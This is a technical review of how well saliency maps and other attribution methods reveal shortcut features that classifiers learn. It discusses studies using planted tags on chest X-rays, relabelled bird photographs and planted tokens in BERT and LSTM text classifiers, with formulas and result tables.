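However, two normal networks can produce different maps. For *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues trained two networks of the same design separately on the same chest X-rays. The average similarity of their SmoothGrad maps was 0.176 for collapsed lungs and 0.270 for pneumonia. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) reports similar values of 0.163 for the gradient and 0.270 for integrated gradients, using two networks trained on separate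 sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs.

These values are lower than the cause-for-concern values, although the two sets can't be compared directly because the images and networks were different. Still, they show that a similarity of 0.35 is not by itself a sign of a shortcut. The cause-for-concern measure needs a baseline that compares normal networks with each other on the same task. Without one, we can't tell from the results whether the maps hide the shortcut or reveal it.

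Smooth maps can also score high on the similarity index even when their most highlighted areas differ. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, the two networks' Grad-CAM maps had a similarity of 0.872 because Grad-CAM produces large smooth blocks. But of the pixels that ranked among the 500 most highlighted in at least one map, only about 11% did so in both.

Adebayo and colleagues also note that false-alarm values were typically higher than cause-for-concern values, and infer that the methods are more likely to raise a false alarm than to reveal a defect. But the two measures can't be compared in this way, because the false-alarm comparison uses images that contain the tag, and an outline of the tag in both maps would raise their similarity.

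### Two hundred people judge the networks

The user study gives more direct evidence about unknown signals. Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and told one group about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores for named concepts, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

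| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Network with shortcut, not told | Network with shortcut, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without the warning about possible signals, every group's median rating for the network with the shortcut was at or above the midpoint of the scale. Among people who received the warning, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected the network, so the warning was not enough to make the SmoothGrad maps effective.

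The maps still seem to have had some effect. Among people who had no warning, the median rating for the network with the shortcut was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with SmoothGrad, a difference the researchers mark as statistically significant. The rating for the normal network stayed at 4. People may have noticed something odd in the maps without being sure enough to reject the network. This is still a poor safeguard, because a team that rated the network 3 could easily deploy it.

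TCAV helped only when someone tested the right concept. In the researchers' comparison, it detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but performed poorly on the blur. Its scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, did not differ significantly between networks with and without the shortcut. The researchers also tried to find concepts automatically by dividing images into segments. This isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and failed for the stripes and the blur.

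Real chest X-rays pose a similar problem, since nobody has planted a signal and the user must judge whether a map looks right. In November 2026, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* tested whether the concentration of a map on the chest separated correct findings from wrong ones, using 303,768 decisions from each of two networks. At the training hospital, the AUC was 0.484 for one network and 0.524 for the other, which is about chance. The networks' own confidence had AUCs of 0.646 and 0.660.

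Adding the map measure to a confidence-based detector barely improved it at any of the three sites. For one network it made the detector worse in Vietnam, because the relation between concentrated maps and correct findings had reversed between the hospitals. The study examined errors in general rather than a known shortcut, and a shortcut inside the chest would not lower the measure. Still, the study shows that a map focused on the right part of the body is weak evidence that a particular prediction is correct.

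### Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the measures used by Adebayo and colleagues are hard to interpret. They tested these measures on artificial heatmaps for a network that distinguishes hearts from ovals, with a stripe as the planted feature. The ideal heatmaps highlighted the stripe for a network that relied on it and the shape for one that didn't. Other heatmaps were pure noise.

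| Artificial heatmap | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | Explainer Divergence Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.823 |
| Ideal with added noise | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.702 |
| Pure noise | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.512 |

The older measures barely distinguish a perfect heatmap from a useless one. By contrast, Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between two images of random noise. The scale of the values could explain this difference, because the similarity index is high for faint noise and low for strong noise. A value such as 0.7 means little unless researchers also report the score for noise on the same task.

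The Explainer Divergence Score replaces the similarity index with a classifier. Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 networks that relied on a planted feature and 100 that did not. They used maps from 70 networks of each kind to train the classifier to predict, from a single map, which kind of network had produced it. The score is its accuracy on maps from the remaining 60 networks, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

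The idea comes from information theory. Let P be the distribution of maps from networks with the shortcut and Q the distribution from networks without it. If the second classifier is as good as possible and maps of both kinds are equally common, its average loss in bits is

loss = 1 − JS(P, Q)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A low loss therefore means the maps contain a lot of information about the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead because their classifiers were often not good enough for this equation to hold.

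They then tested integrated gradients on two sets of simple generated images. The planted feature was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image. On flat shapes, the scores were 0.80 for the square, 0.83 for the stripe and 0.72 for the noise. On three-dimensional shapes, they were 0.99 to 1.00. Even when an image lacked the planted feature and belonged to a class that had never had it, the scores were 0.59 to 0.69 on flat shapes and 0.98 to 1.00 on three-dimensional ones. People could see no obvious sign of the shortcut in the maps for these three-dimensional images.

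These results show that maps can contain information that people don't see, but not that the maps are faithful. For images from unrelated classes that lack the planted feature, the ideal heatmap highlights the shape for both kinds of network, so it scores only 0.49. The real maps scored higher on these images because the second classifier used some other difference between the networks, possibly a faint texture unrelated to the credit that the planted feature deserves.

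The signal is also partly known in this test, because the second classifier learns from maps of 70 networks labeled as relying on the same planted feature. A hospital with one network and no idea what is wrong with it has no such training set. The OSCAR test of Achara and colleagues needs only three networks, but it also requires a suspected attribute. So the user study's finding about people who had no warning still stands, even though the maps may contain more information than those people could use.

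### When the shortcut is not in the picture

If a network relies on a hospital tag and the image has none, the missing tag may lower the score, but the map has no tag to highlight. A gradient map might highlight the empty corner where a tag would matter, but a user would have trouble telling why. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users to inspect images that contain the suspected signal and to compute the map for the class associated with it. Users can follow this advice only if they already suspect a particular signal.

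In October 2025, Bacha and George demonstrated the problem in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* with photographs of sheep and cows. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep and left the test images unchanged. The network learned to identify sheep by the square, so it often classified test images of sheep as cows. For one such image, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep.

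That map may be correct. Since the square was missing, the network may have based its score for this picture on the animal's body. But the map doesn't explain the error, and a user might conclude from it that the network had used the right part of the picture and simply confused two animals.

Bacha and George traced the prediction back to the training images instead. Each labelled image has a loss L, which is large when the network's answer is wrong. The gradient of L with respect to the network's internal values θ describes how those values would have to change to alter the loss. If the gradients for a training image and a test image point in similar directions, a training step that reduces the loss on one should also reduce it on the other. The method measures this with the cosine of the angle between them:

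S(train, test) = cos( ∇θ L(train), ∇θ L(test) )

A score near 1 marks a training image that supports the test image's correct label, and a negative score marks one that works against it. The method then asks which pixels of the training image affect this score:

map = ∂S(train, test) / ∂x_train

The map is drawn over a training image, but it is specific to one test prediction. For a training picture with a dog and a person, the map highlighted the dog when the test image showed a dog and the person when the test image showed a person.

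For the misclassified sheep, the training images with the highest scores were sheep with the red square. This ranking alone would not have been enough to identify the shortcut, because the researchers had put the square in the training images of sheep, so any influential sheep would probably have had it. The maps of these training images singled out the square by highlighting it more than the animal.

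Bacha and George tested whether the highlighted pixels mattered, using 1,000 pairs of training and test images from CIFAR-10. For each pair, they kept the 20% of the training image's pixels with the most credit, replaced the rest with an average value, and trained the model for one more step on the altered image. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% instead. When they kept 70% of the pixels, the advantage over random selection was no longer statistically clear.

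In another experiment, they varied the share of dog training images with a coloured patch from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the network classified more ships with the patch as dogs, and more of the top 10% of pixels in the training maps fell inside the patch. The pixel share may have risen partly because more of the selected training images contained a patch. The test images also had the patch, so an ordinary heatmap might have revealed the shortcut too. The evidence that the method can find a shortcut missing from the test image therefore comes mainly from the sheep example.

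The method needs access to the training images, which a hospital that buys a finished classifier may not have. It also relies on a gradient map, which might highlight a bright red square even if the network did not use it. Bacha and George did not test directly for such false alarms, which would have required a patch that was common in the training images but had no effect on the network.

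## Relabelled bird photographs: how much credit reaches the feature in use

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested a shortcut that fills most of the picture. They cut birds and dogs out of photographs, pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, and trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When they tested it on backgrounds without any animals, it answered "bird" for skies and "dog" for bamboo forests 97% of the time.

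### Animals on matching backgrounds

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the network had learned the background. They computed maps for 190 pictures with 15 attribution methods and compared them with two ideal maps, using the structural similarity index. The strict ideal map highlights the whole background and leaves the animal dark. The relaxed one also leaves the animal dark, but its background comes from the method's own map of the same scene without an animal. These are the results for eight of the methods:

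| Method | Similarity to strict map | Similarity to relaxed map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |

VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of a picture, where SmoothGrad takes their average.

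The researchers read both columns as evidence that the maps identify the background. The relaxed column is weak evidence, because it mainly measures whether pasting in an animal changes the rest of the map. A simple edge filter would probably score well on it too, since bamboo has the same edges with or without a dog in front of it. The last two methods probably produce nearly black maps, which would explain why their maps with and without the animal match so well but match an evenly bright background so badly.

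The study also included 54 people from a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported experience with machine learning. They acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each network for sale. One network had learned ten breeds from photographs that gave each breed its own background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees. The table shows the average ratings.

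| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| With the background shortcut | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

People who saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps rated the network with the shortcut much lower than the normal one, while those who saw integrated gradients rated it slightly higher. People more firmly rejected a network trained on random labels and one with a reset final layer, mostly because those networks named the wrong breeds. The network with the shortcut usually named the right breeds, so its predictions didn't give people the same reason to reject it.

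The maps may not be the only reason for the low ratings. The researchers tested this network on pictures with the replaced backgrounds, which people may have found odd, and nobody rated the networks without seeing maps.

### Why the correct map was unknown

The network's 97% accuracy on backgrounds alone shows that the background is enough for it, but not that it ignores the animal. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate on backgrounds alone, on animals alone and on both together. A map that highlights the dog may therefore be right, even though it is an error by the standard of the strict ideal map. This means we can't tell how much of the shortfall in the gradient map's score of 0.62 is the method's fault.

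The strict map was a guess about what the network used, based on how the researchers had built the data. An outline of the bird is no safer a guess, because the classifier may also use the background, as Domeniconi and colleagues point out.

### Relabelling the photographs

Zhou and colleagues solved this problem by making the original content of the pictures useless for predicting the label. They collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species and paired species that networks often confuse, such as two kinds of tern. They kept each photograph's original label with probability r and otherwise switched it to the other species in the pair. Then they changed part of the picture according to the new label, for example by adding a watermark to every photograph with the positive label and no others.

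Consider a classifier that ignores the watermark and identifies the species with accuracy q. It matches the new label if it is right about the species and the label stayed the same, or if it is wrong and the label switched:

accuracy = q r + (1 − q)(1 − r)

With r = 0.8, a classifier that always recognises the species gets 80% of the new labels right. One that recognises it 90% of the time gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. The formula is a straight line in q, so its highest value must be at one of the ends, which are r for q = 1 and 1 − r for q = 0. Therefore

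accuracy without the watermark ≤ max(r, 1 − r)

A network that reaches 95% with r = 0.8 must be using the watermark. Luck is a very unlikely explanation, even on a small test set. With 200 photographs, a classifier whose true accuracy is 80% has about a one in a billion chance of getting 190 or more right. At r = 0.5, the new labels are coin flips, and no classifier can beat 50% without the watermark.

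The researchers used five kinds of change, each limited to a known region:

- a blur outside a central circle
- a darker centre
- a shifted hue in a vertical stripe
- random noise in a vertical stripe
- a watermark with the letters "IMG" and four digits

The region has to include every place where a change could appear. If positive photographs have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a network could recognise a negative photograph by the missing watermark at the top. Credit in either place would therefore be correct.

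If sᵢ is the score of pixel i, the attribution percentage of a region F is its share of the total credit, regardless of sign:

Attr%(F) = Σ |sᵢ| over pixels in F / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

For a nearly perfect network at r = 0.5, Zhou and colleagues expect this share to be close to 100%, whatever the size of the region. A map of random scores would give the region a share equal to the fraction of the image it covers.

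That expectation is somewhat too strict for a few of the changes. To judge whether the centre of a photograph is unusually dark, a network may compare it with the surroundings. The surroundings are unrelated to the new label, but they can help as the suppressor variable does in the two-feature model, and it would then be correct for a map to give them some credit. A network has less need for this comparison when detecting a watermark. The network's score may also respond slightly to the bird even if the network's decisions do not depend on the bird.

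### Where the credit went

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks at r = 0.5, each on a random pair of similar species and a random kind of change. The networks started from random weights rather than pretrained ones. 70% of them reached an accuracy above 95%, and the researchers computed maps for those networks with the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP.

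No method consistently came near 100%. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the credit on a region that covered 40% of the image. That is a little over three times as much credit per pixel inside the region as outside it. It is also about halfway between the scores of a random map and a perfect one. Even SHAP's result depended strongly on the kind of change.

Since the shares add up to 100%, the 31% that SHAP assigns outside the region reduces the region's share. SHAP therefore understates the feature that the network uses and gives importance to feathers or leaves, which can't have helped the network predict the label unless it compared the region with its surroundings. How much this would mislead someone depends on where the credit falls. If it is spread thinly over the rest of the picture, it may look like faint noise, but if it is concentrated on the beak, it suggests that the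 network recognises the species.

As in the hospital-tag study, a correlation with the label can't explain these false alarms, because relabelling at r = 0.5 removes any link between the bird and the new label.

At higher values of r, the bird also predicts the label, so the network can use it. Zhou and colleagues trained another 120 networks with r between 0.5 and 1, all more than 95% accurate. Using the Shapley value to divide up a perfect network's accuracy would give the changed region a share of at least 1.5 − r, or 70% at r = 0.8. The share SHAP gave to watermarks fell as r rose, as it should, but there was no such trend for the other kinds of change. The gradient's share stayed within the expected range only for photographs with the watermark. This is weaker evidence against the methods than the result at r = 0.5, because the expected share is based on accuracy over a whole dataset,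 while a map explains the score of one picture.

The researchers also tracked the maps during training. As a network's accuracy rises above 50%, it must be relying more on the change, so the changed region's share of the attribution should grow. That share grew steadily for SHAP on watermarks, but the trend was slight or noisy for the other combinations of method and change.

### Faint changes and missing ones

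A network that depends on a faint watermark uses it as much as one that depends on a bold watermark, so a good map should highlight both. To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained groups of five networks. Within each group, the changed region stayed the same but the change became more visible, for instance as the font size rose from 7 to 15 pixels. SHAP gave more credit to larger watermarks. The other combinations of method and change showed no consistent trend as the change became more visible. SHAP's pattern makes it less useful for finding unknown shortcuts, since people can often find a bold watermark without a heatmap.

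The maps also tended to be better at showing a watermark than at showing that one was missing. In these experiments, photographs with the negative label had no watermark, and a correct map would highlight the empty region where one could have been. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks detect the watermark and otherwise default to the negative class. Methods such as LIME cover parts of a photograph, which can hide a watermark but is unlikely to create one. Someone who sees the bird highlighted may wrongly conclude that the network used the bird.

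Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study the same problem in networks trained on ordinary photographs. In such a network, the absence of a similar breed's snout may count as evidence for "Irish setter". They define a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's activation. Pictures of Irish setters normally don't contain the other breed's snout, so a heatmap for "Irish setter" on those pictures can't highlight it.

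As a remedy, Hesse and colleagues propose computing the map for a class on pictures of other classes. On a picture of a spaniel, the spaniel's snout should get negative credit for "Irish setter". On a watermarked bird photograph, the watermark should get negative credit in the map for the negative class. This requires a method that keeps the sign of its scores, which many methods discard. Hesse and colleagues also warn that maps can be noisy, so negative credit alone does not prove that the network uses the absence of a feature. The user learns about the network's general rule from other pictures, but the map of the unmarked photograph stays as uninformative as before.

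Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before using a method on a real network. Developers should train networks that are certain to use a known feature and check that the method highlights it. This is an easy way to rule out bad methods. But a method that highlights a watermark may still miss a blur or a shift in hue, and the developers don't know which kind of shortcut their real network has.

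### Properties that share the same pixels

The experiments changed the hue of a stripe in some photographs and added noise to a stripe in others. Even a map that correctly put all its credit on the stripe would not show whether the network responded to colour or to noise. *Explaining in Style* (2021) describes this as a general limit of heatmaps, which poorly explain attributes that have no particular location, such as size and colour.

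Maps may also draw attention away from such properties. In the user study reported in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people who saw maps named parts such as legs and tails as relevant to the network more often, and colour and background less often, than people who did not see maps.

*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) gives an example with two face classifiers, one for big noses and one for pointy noses. Gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation maps highlighted the nose for both. Someone comparing these maps might conclude that the classifiers use the same feature, although they respond to nearly opposite shapes.

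To tell them apart, Cohen and colleagues edit the face and observe both scores. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code z and rebuilds it as D(z), keeps the edited faces realistic. The method shifts the code in the direction that lowers the score of the first classifier, f:

z′ = z − λ ∂f(D(z))/∂z

It searches for a step size λ that lowers the score by 0.6, or stops if the score starts to rise. Then it gives the edited face to the second classifier, g, and compares the two changes:

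relative change = [ g(D(z′)) − g(D(z)) ] / [ f(D(z′)) − f(D(z)) ]

The relative change is 1 when both scores move together, 0 when the second does not move, and −1 when it moves equally far in the opposite direction. Edits that lowered the pointy-nose score gave an average relative change of −0.86 for the big-nose score. In the other direction, the value was −0.42.

The same method revealed a correlation that the classifiers seemed not to use. "Big nose" and "male" often went together in both the training labels and the predictions. But edits that lowered the big-nose score left the male score unchanged on average, and edits that lowered the male score produced a relative change of only 0.24 in the big-nose score.

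A value near zero is not conclusive, because the second classifier may also use a shortcut. Cohen and colleagues imagine a cow classifier that uses only the beach and a beach classifier that uses only the cow. Removing the beach would change the first score but not the second, hiding the first classifier's dependence on the beach. The autoencoder may also be unable to change the relevant feature. To check the method against a known dependence, they added 0.3 times the score for arched eyebrows to a smile classifier's score. In their example, the relative change between smiling and arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97.

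### Hiding whole concepts

In October, *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method that credits named concepts instead of pixels. For the concept "smiling", for example, a model that matches images with text selects the 50 pictures that best fit the word and finds the matching patches in each. The method hides those patches and measures how much the classifier's output falls. A concept's score is the average fall divided by its standard deviation, so erratic results lower the score.

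In their main tests, Tokas and colleagues compared these scores with a ground truth that they also obtained by hiding concepts, which could favour their method. They therefore added a test with a planted shortcut, a solid block of colour at a fixed position in some of the training images, with a different colour for each class. They increased the share of images with the block from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points and trained one classifier at each step. As the share rose, the classifiers relied more on the block and did worse on images without it.

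A method that reflects this should give less credit to real concepts as a classifier relies more on the shortcut. The researchers averaged the size of the scores over 26 concepts for faces and 103 for photographs of objects and scenes. They then correlated this average with each classifier's accuracy on images without the block minus its accuracy on images that had the block as often as its training images did. This difference starts near zero and becomes more negative as the classifiers rely more on the block, so a good method should have a strong positive correlation. The correlation should also be strongly positive if the measure is just accuracy on images without the block, as the paper says in one place.

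| Method | Objects and scenes | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | −0.42 | 0.27 |
| Concept bottleneck, ResNet-18 | −0.28 | −0.84 |
| Concept bottleneck, CLIP | −0.62 | 0.71 |
| Concept bottleneck, SigLIP | −0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hide and Seek | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The three concept bottleneck methods each train a second model to predict the classifier's output from a list of concepts, then use the second model's weights as the scores. They differ in which network detects the concepts.

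Only Hide and Seek had a strong positive correlation on both datasets. However, the test did not require any method to find the block. It measured the total credit for real concepts, and a method could get that total right while dividing it wrongly among them. A method that only ranks concepts against each other could also fail even if its ranking was right, since its average score need not shrink when all the concepts lose influence. Tokas and colleagues blame the −0.84 on a similar problem of scale. They say the imitating model's weights became arbitrarily large when the face classifier had learned only from images with the block.

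Hiding patches also brings back the problem of shared pixels. A patch that covers the mouth to hide a smile also covers lipstick, so the method could give "smiling" a high score even if the classifier responds only to lipstick. One of the method's seven ways of hiding a patch changes the hue and keeps the shape, which might separate the two in some pictures. The method can't score concepts such as lighting, because they have no patch to hide.

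## Planted words in reviews and comments

Attribution methods designed for images also work on text, and experimenters can plant a word in a review just as they plant a tag on an X-ray. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted words that decided the label. The method that found these words almost perfectly in one kind of text classifier often found only half of them in another.

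### Turning a gradient into a score for a word

A text classifier first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. In the standard version of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, each embedding has 768 numbers. The gradient for one token therefore also has 768 numbers, but a heatmap shows a single score per token.

Write xᵢ for the embedding of token i and gᵢ for the gradient of the class score with respect to it. One option is the L2 norm, the length of the gradient vector:

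‖gᵢ‖ = √( gᵢ₁² + gᵢ₂² + … )

Other researchers take the mean of the numbers in gᵢ. Gradient times input multiplies each number in gᵢ by the matching number in xᵢ and adds up the products. These choices can rank the same words differently, as an invented example with two-number embeddings shows:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (4, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient | (3, −4) | (1, 1) |
| L2 norm | 5 | 1.4 |
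| Mean | −0.5 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 2 |

The L2 norm of the gradient is the fastest rate at which the score can change when the embedding moves in any direction. It is never negative, so it can't show whether a word counts for or against the predicted class. Gradient times input is the rate at which the score changes as the embedding is scaled up, and it can be positive or negative.

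The methods also disagree in practice. For one film review and one BERT classifier, Bastings and colleagues found that the L2 norm gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer could not have used these maps to determine whether the classifier relied on actors' names.

### Three shortcuts and a check that the classifier uses them

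Bastings and colleagues used three datasets. SST2 contains film review sentences of about 20 tokens, IMDB contains film reviews about ten times as long, and the third contains Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. They added special tokens that did not occur in the original texts, here written #0 and #1, and defined three shortcuts:

- **Single token:** #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
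- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 have these meanings only if a third special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both #0 and #1 are in the text, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The two-token versions imitate shortcuts in real data. Sentiment classifiers trained on IMDB learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", where the 3 alone does not indicate a negative review.

To create a planted example, the researchers copied a random text, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label according to the shortcut. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens into some original texts without changing the label, so that a token alone would not determine the label.

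They trained two kinds of classifier on each dataset: an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, here in both directions, and BERT, which relates all the tokens in a text to one another. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, every classifier was at least 99.7% accurate, while control classifiers trained on the original data scored 50%. The rest of the text did not help predict these labels, so the accurate classifiers must have used the planted tokens. The same reasoning applied to the relabelled bird photographs.

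The check is weaker for the token in context. Every planted test text contained the context token, so a classifier could have scored 100% using only #0 or #1. Training discouraged this, but the test accuracy does not rule it out. LIME gives better evidence that the LSTM used the context token. On Wikipedia comments, one version of LIME found 96% of the planted tokens for the LSTM, which would have been very unlikely if removing the context token had no effect.

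The main measure is precision at k, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut:

precision at k = (planted tokens among the k highest scores) / k

For example, the text "a #1 slow and #0 pointless film" has the label 1 because #1 comes first. If a method ranks #1, "pointless", "slow", "a" and #0 highest, in that order, only one of its top two tokens is planted, so the precision is ½. Another measure, the rank, is how far down the list a reader must go to find every planted token, which is 5 here. Both measures are averaged over all the test texts.

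### The L2 norm works on BERT and often fails on the LSTM

The table shows the lowest and highest precision across the three datasets. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text, made by replacing words with BERT's or the LSTM's token for unknown words.

| Classifier and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient L2 norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
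| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |
| BERT, gradient L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
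| BERT, LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |

On BERT, the L2 norm found nearly all the planted tokens. On the LSTM, its precision was about 0.5 for every two-token shortcut, which is what a method would score if it always found one token and missed the other. Gradient times input found all the single-token shortcuts on the LSTM but as few as 29% of them on BERT. It also did much worse on the LSTM when the shortcut needed a context token, so a good result on the simplest shortcut does not carry over to slightly harder ones.

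Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients may be less noisy because it has residual connections, which carry each layer's input past that layer, but they did not test this. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences in the table may not be reliable, but the gap between the two architectures is large and appears in all three datasets.

Gradient times input had low precision on BERT, but it seems to have often given the planted token a large score with the wrong sign rather than a small score. On SST2, the single planted token came first in 29% of the texts, yet its average rank was 17, so its average rank in the other texts must have been about 24, close to the end of a short sentence. The same calculation for IMDB gives a rank of about 257, whereas random scores placed the token at about 120 in the LSTM tests. These low positions suggest a wrong sign because the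 most negative scores are at the bottom of the list. Someone who looks only at the strength of the colours might still notice the token, but would be misled about its effect.

Averaging the numbers in the gradient also did badly on BERT, with a precision of 0.34 to 0.46. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) reported that gradient methods found only 12% to 13% of the single tokens planted in SST2, and Bastings and colleagues blame averaging for that failure. The L2 norm of the same gradients finds 99% of those tokens, so developers who read only the 2021 result might have wrongly concluded that gradients can't reveal such shortcuts in BERT.

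### Choosing what stands for a missing word

Integrated gradients needs a baseline input, and text has no obvious equivalent of the black picture often used for images. Bastings and colleagues tried all-zero embeddings for BERT, as well as the mask token that hides words during its original training and the padding token that fills up short texts.

On SST2's single tokens, precision was 0.29 with zeros, 0.71 with the mask and 0.79 with padding. But on the ordered pair in the same dataset, it was only 0.14 with padding and again 0.71 with the mask. The mask was usually the best of the three, though it scored well below the L2 norm in most tests. Using 1,000 steps along the path instead of 100 hardly changed the results.

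The output that the method explains also matters. A classifier turns its score f into a probability p, and the two gradients are related by

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a single gradient, the factor p(1 − p) is the same for every token, so it can't change their ranking. Integrated gradients adds up gradients from many points along the path, and the factor differs between points, so it can change the ranking. Explaining the probability instead of the score reduced the mask baseline's precision from 0.71 to 0.48 for single tokens in SST2, and from 0.69 to about 0.27 for single tokens in the Wikipedia comments.

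LIME also needs a token to replace the words it removes. With BERT, the unknown-word token mostly worked better than the mask, scoring 0.88 against 0.62, for example, on the token-in-context shortcut in SST2. Bastings and colleagues think this is because the unknown-word token appeared during the classifiers' task training and the mask never did. Hase and colleagues raised the same concern about unfamiliar mask tokens.

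*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attribution scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of a stated set of interventions and the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way. Under this definition, a mask baseline is suitable only for a model whose training data included masked text.

### Ratings in real reviews are harder to find

Planted tokens may make attribution look more reliable than it is on naturally occurring shortcuts. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) applied the L2 norm to BERT and grouped the resulting maps, much as SpRAy does for images. They turned each map into a list with one entry for every word in BERT's vocabulary, kept the five highest scores and set the others to zero, then used a standard clustering method to group similar lists.

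In SST2 with a planted two-token rule, one cluster contained exactly the 227 texts to which the rule applied. However, clustering BERT's internal summaries of the texts, without any attribution, gave the same result, so the planted rule was easy to detect.

For the natural test, they took 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified as negative, 245 of which contained a numerical rating such as "4 / 10". Clustering the maps produced one cluster made up almost entirely of reviews with ratings, but it included only half of the 245. Clustering BERT's internal summaries worked much less well this time, and only 12% of the reviews in the best cluster had a rating. The maps were clearly useful, though they did not bring out every rating.

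In most of the missing reviews, the five highest-scoring tokens included at most one digit. Ebert and colleagues infer that natural patterns are subtler than planted ones. The maps may have failed to highlight ratings that BERT used, or BERT may have classified those reviews by their other words. Removing the ratings and checking whether the predictions change would distinguish the two explanations.

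### Beer reviews where only "a" and "the" matter

Some researchers use a classifier's attention weights as attributions. In an LSTM with attention, each word i has a vector hᵢ, and the classifier bases its prediction on a weighted sum:

h = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

The weights aᵢ are positive and add up to 1, so it is tempting to interpret a large weight as importance.

Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, so only the articles could predict the label. The classifier was over 97% accurate. Yet articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of its attention weight, little more than random weights would have given them. The average share over 11 training runs was 10.3%.

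This is a severe miss if the weights are supposed to show which words the classifier uses, though they may still correctly describe the last step of the calculation. The LSTM computes hᵢ from the surrounding text as well as the word itself, so the vector for "beer" in "the beer" can contain information about "the". Attention to "beer" could then pass on the influence of "the", but the heatmap would highlight only "beer".

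In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues divided each review in half. They made the articles in one half depend on the label, as before, and changed all the articles in the other half to "a" or "the" at random. A good map should highlight the articles that depend on the label but not the random ones. The table gives averages over 11 runs, with each group's share of the words in brackets.

| Half with informative articles | Attention to informative articles | Attention to look-alikes |
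|---|---|---|
| First | 15.9% (4.1%) | 5.9% (3.8%) |
| Second | 12.0% (3.8%) | 12.6% (4.1%) |

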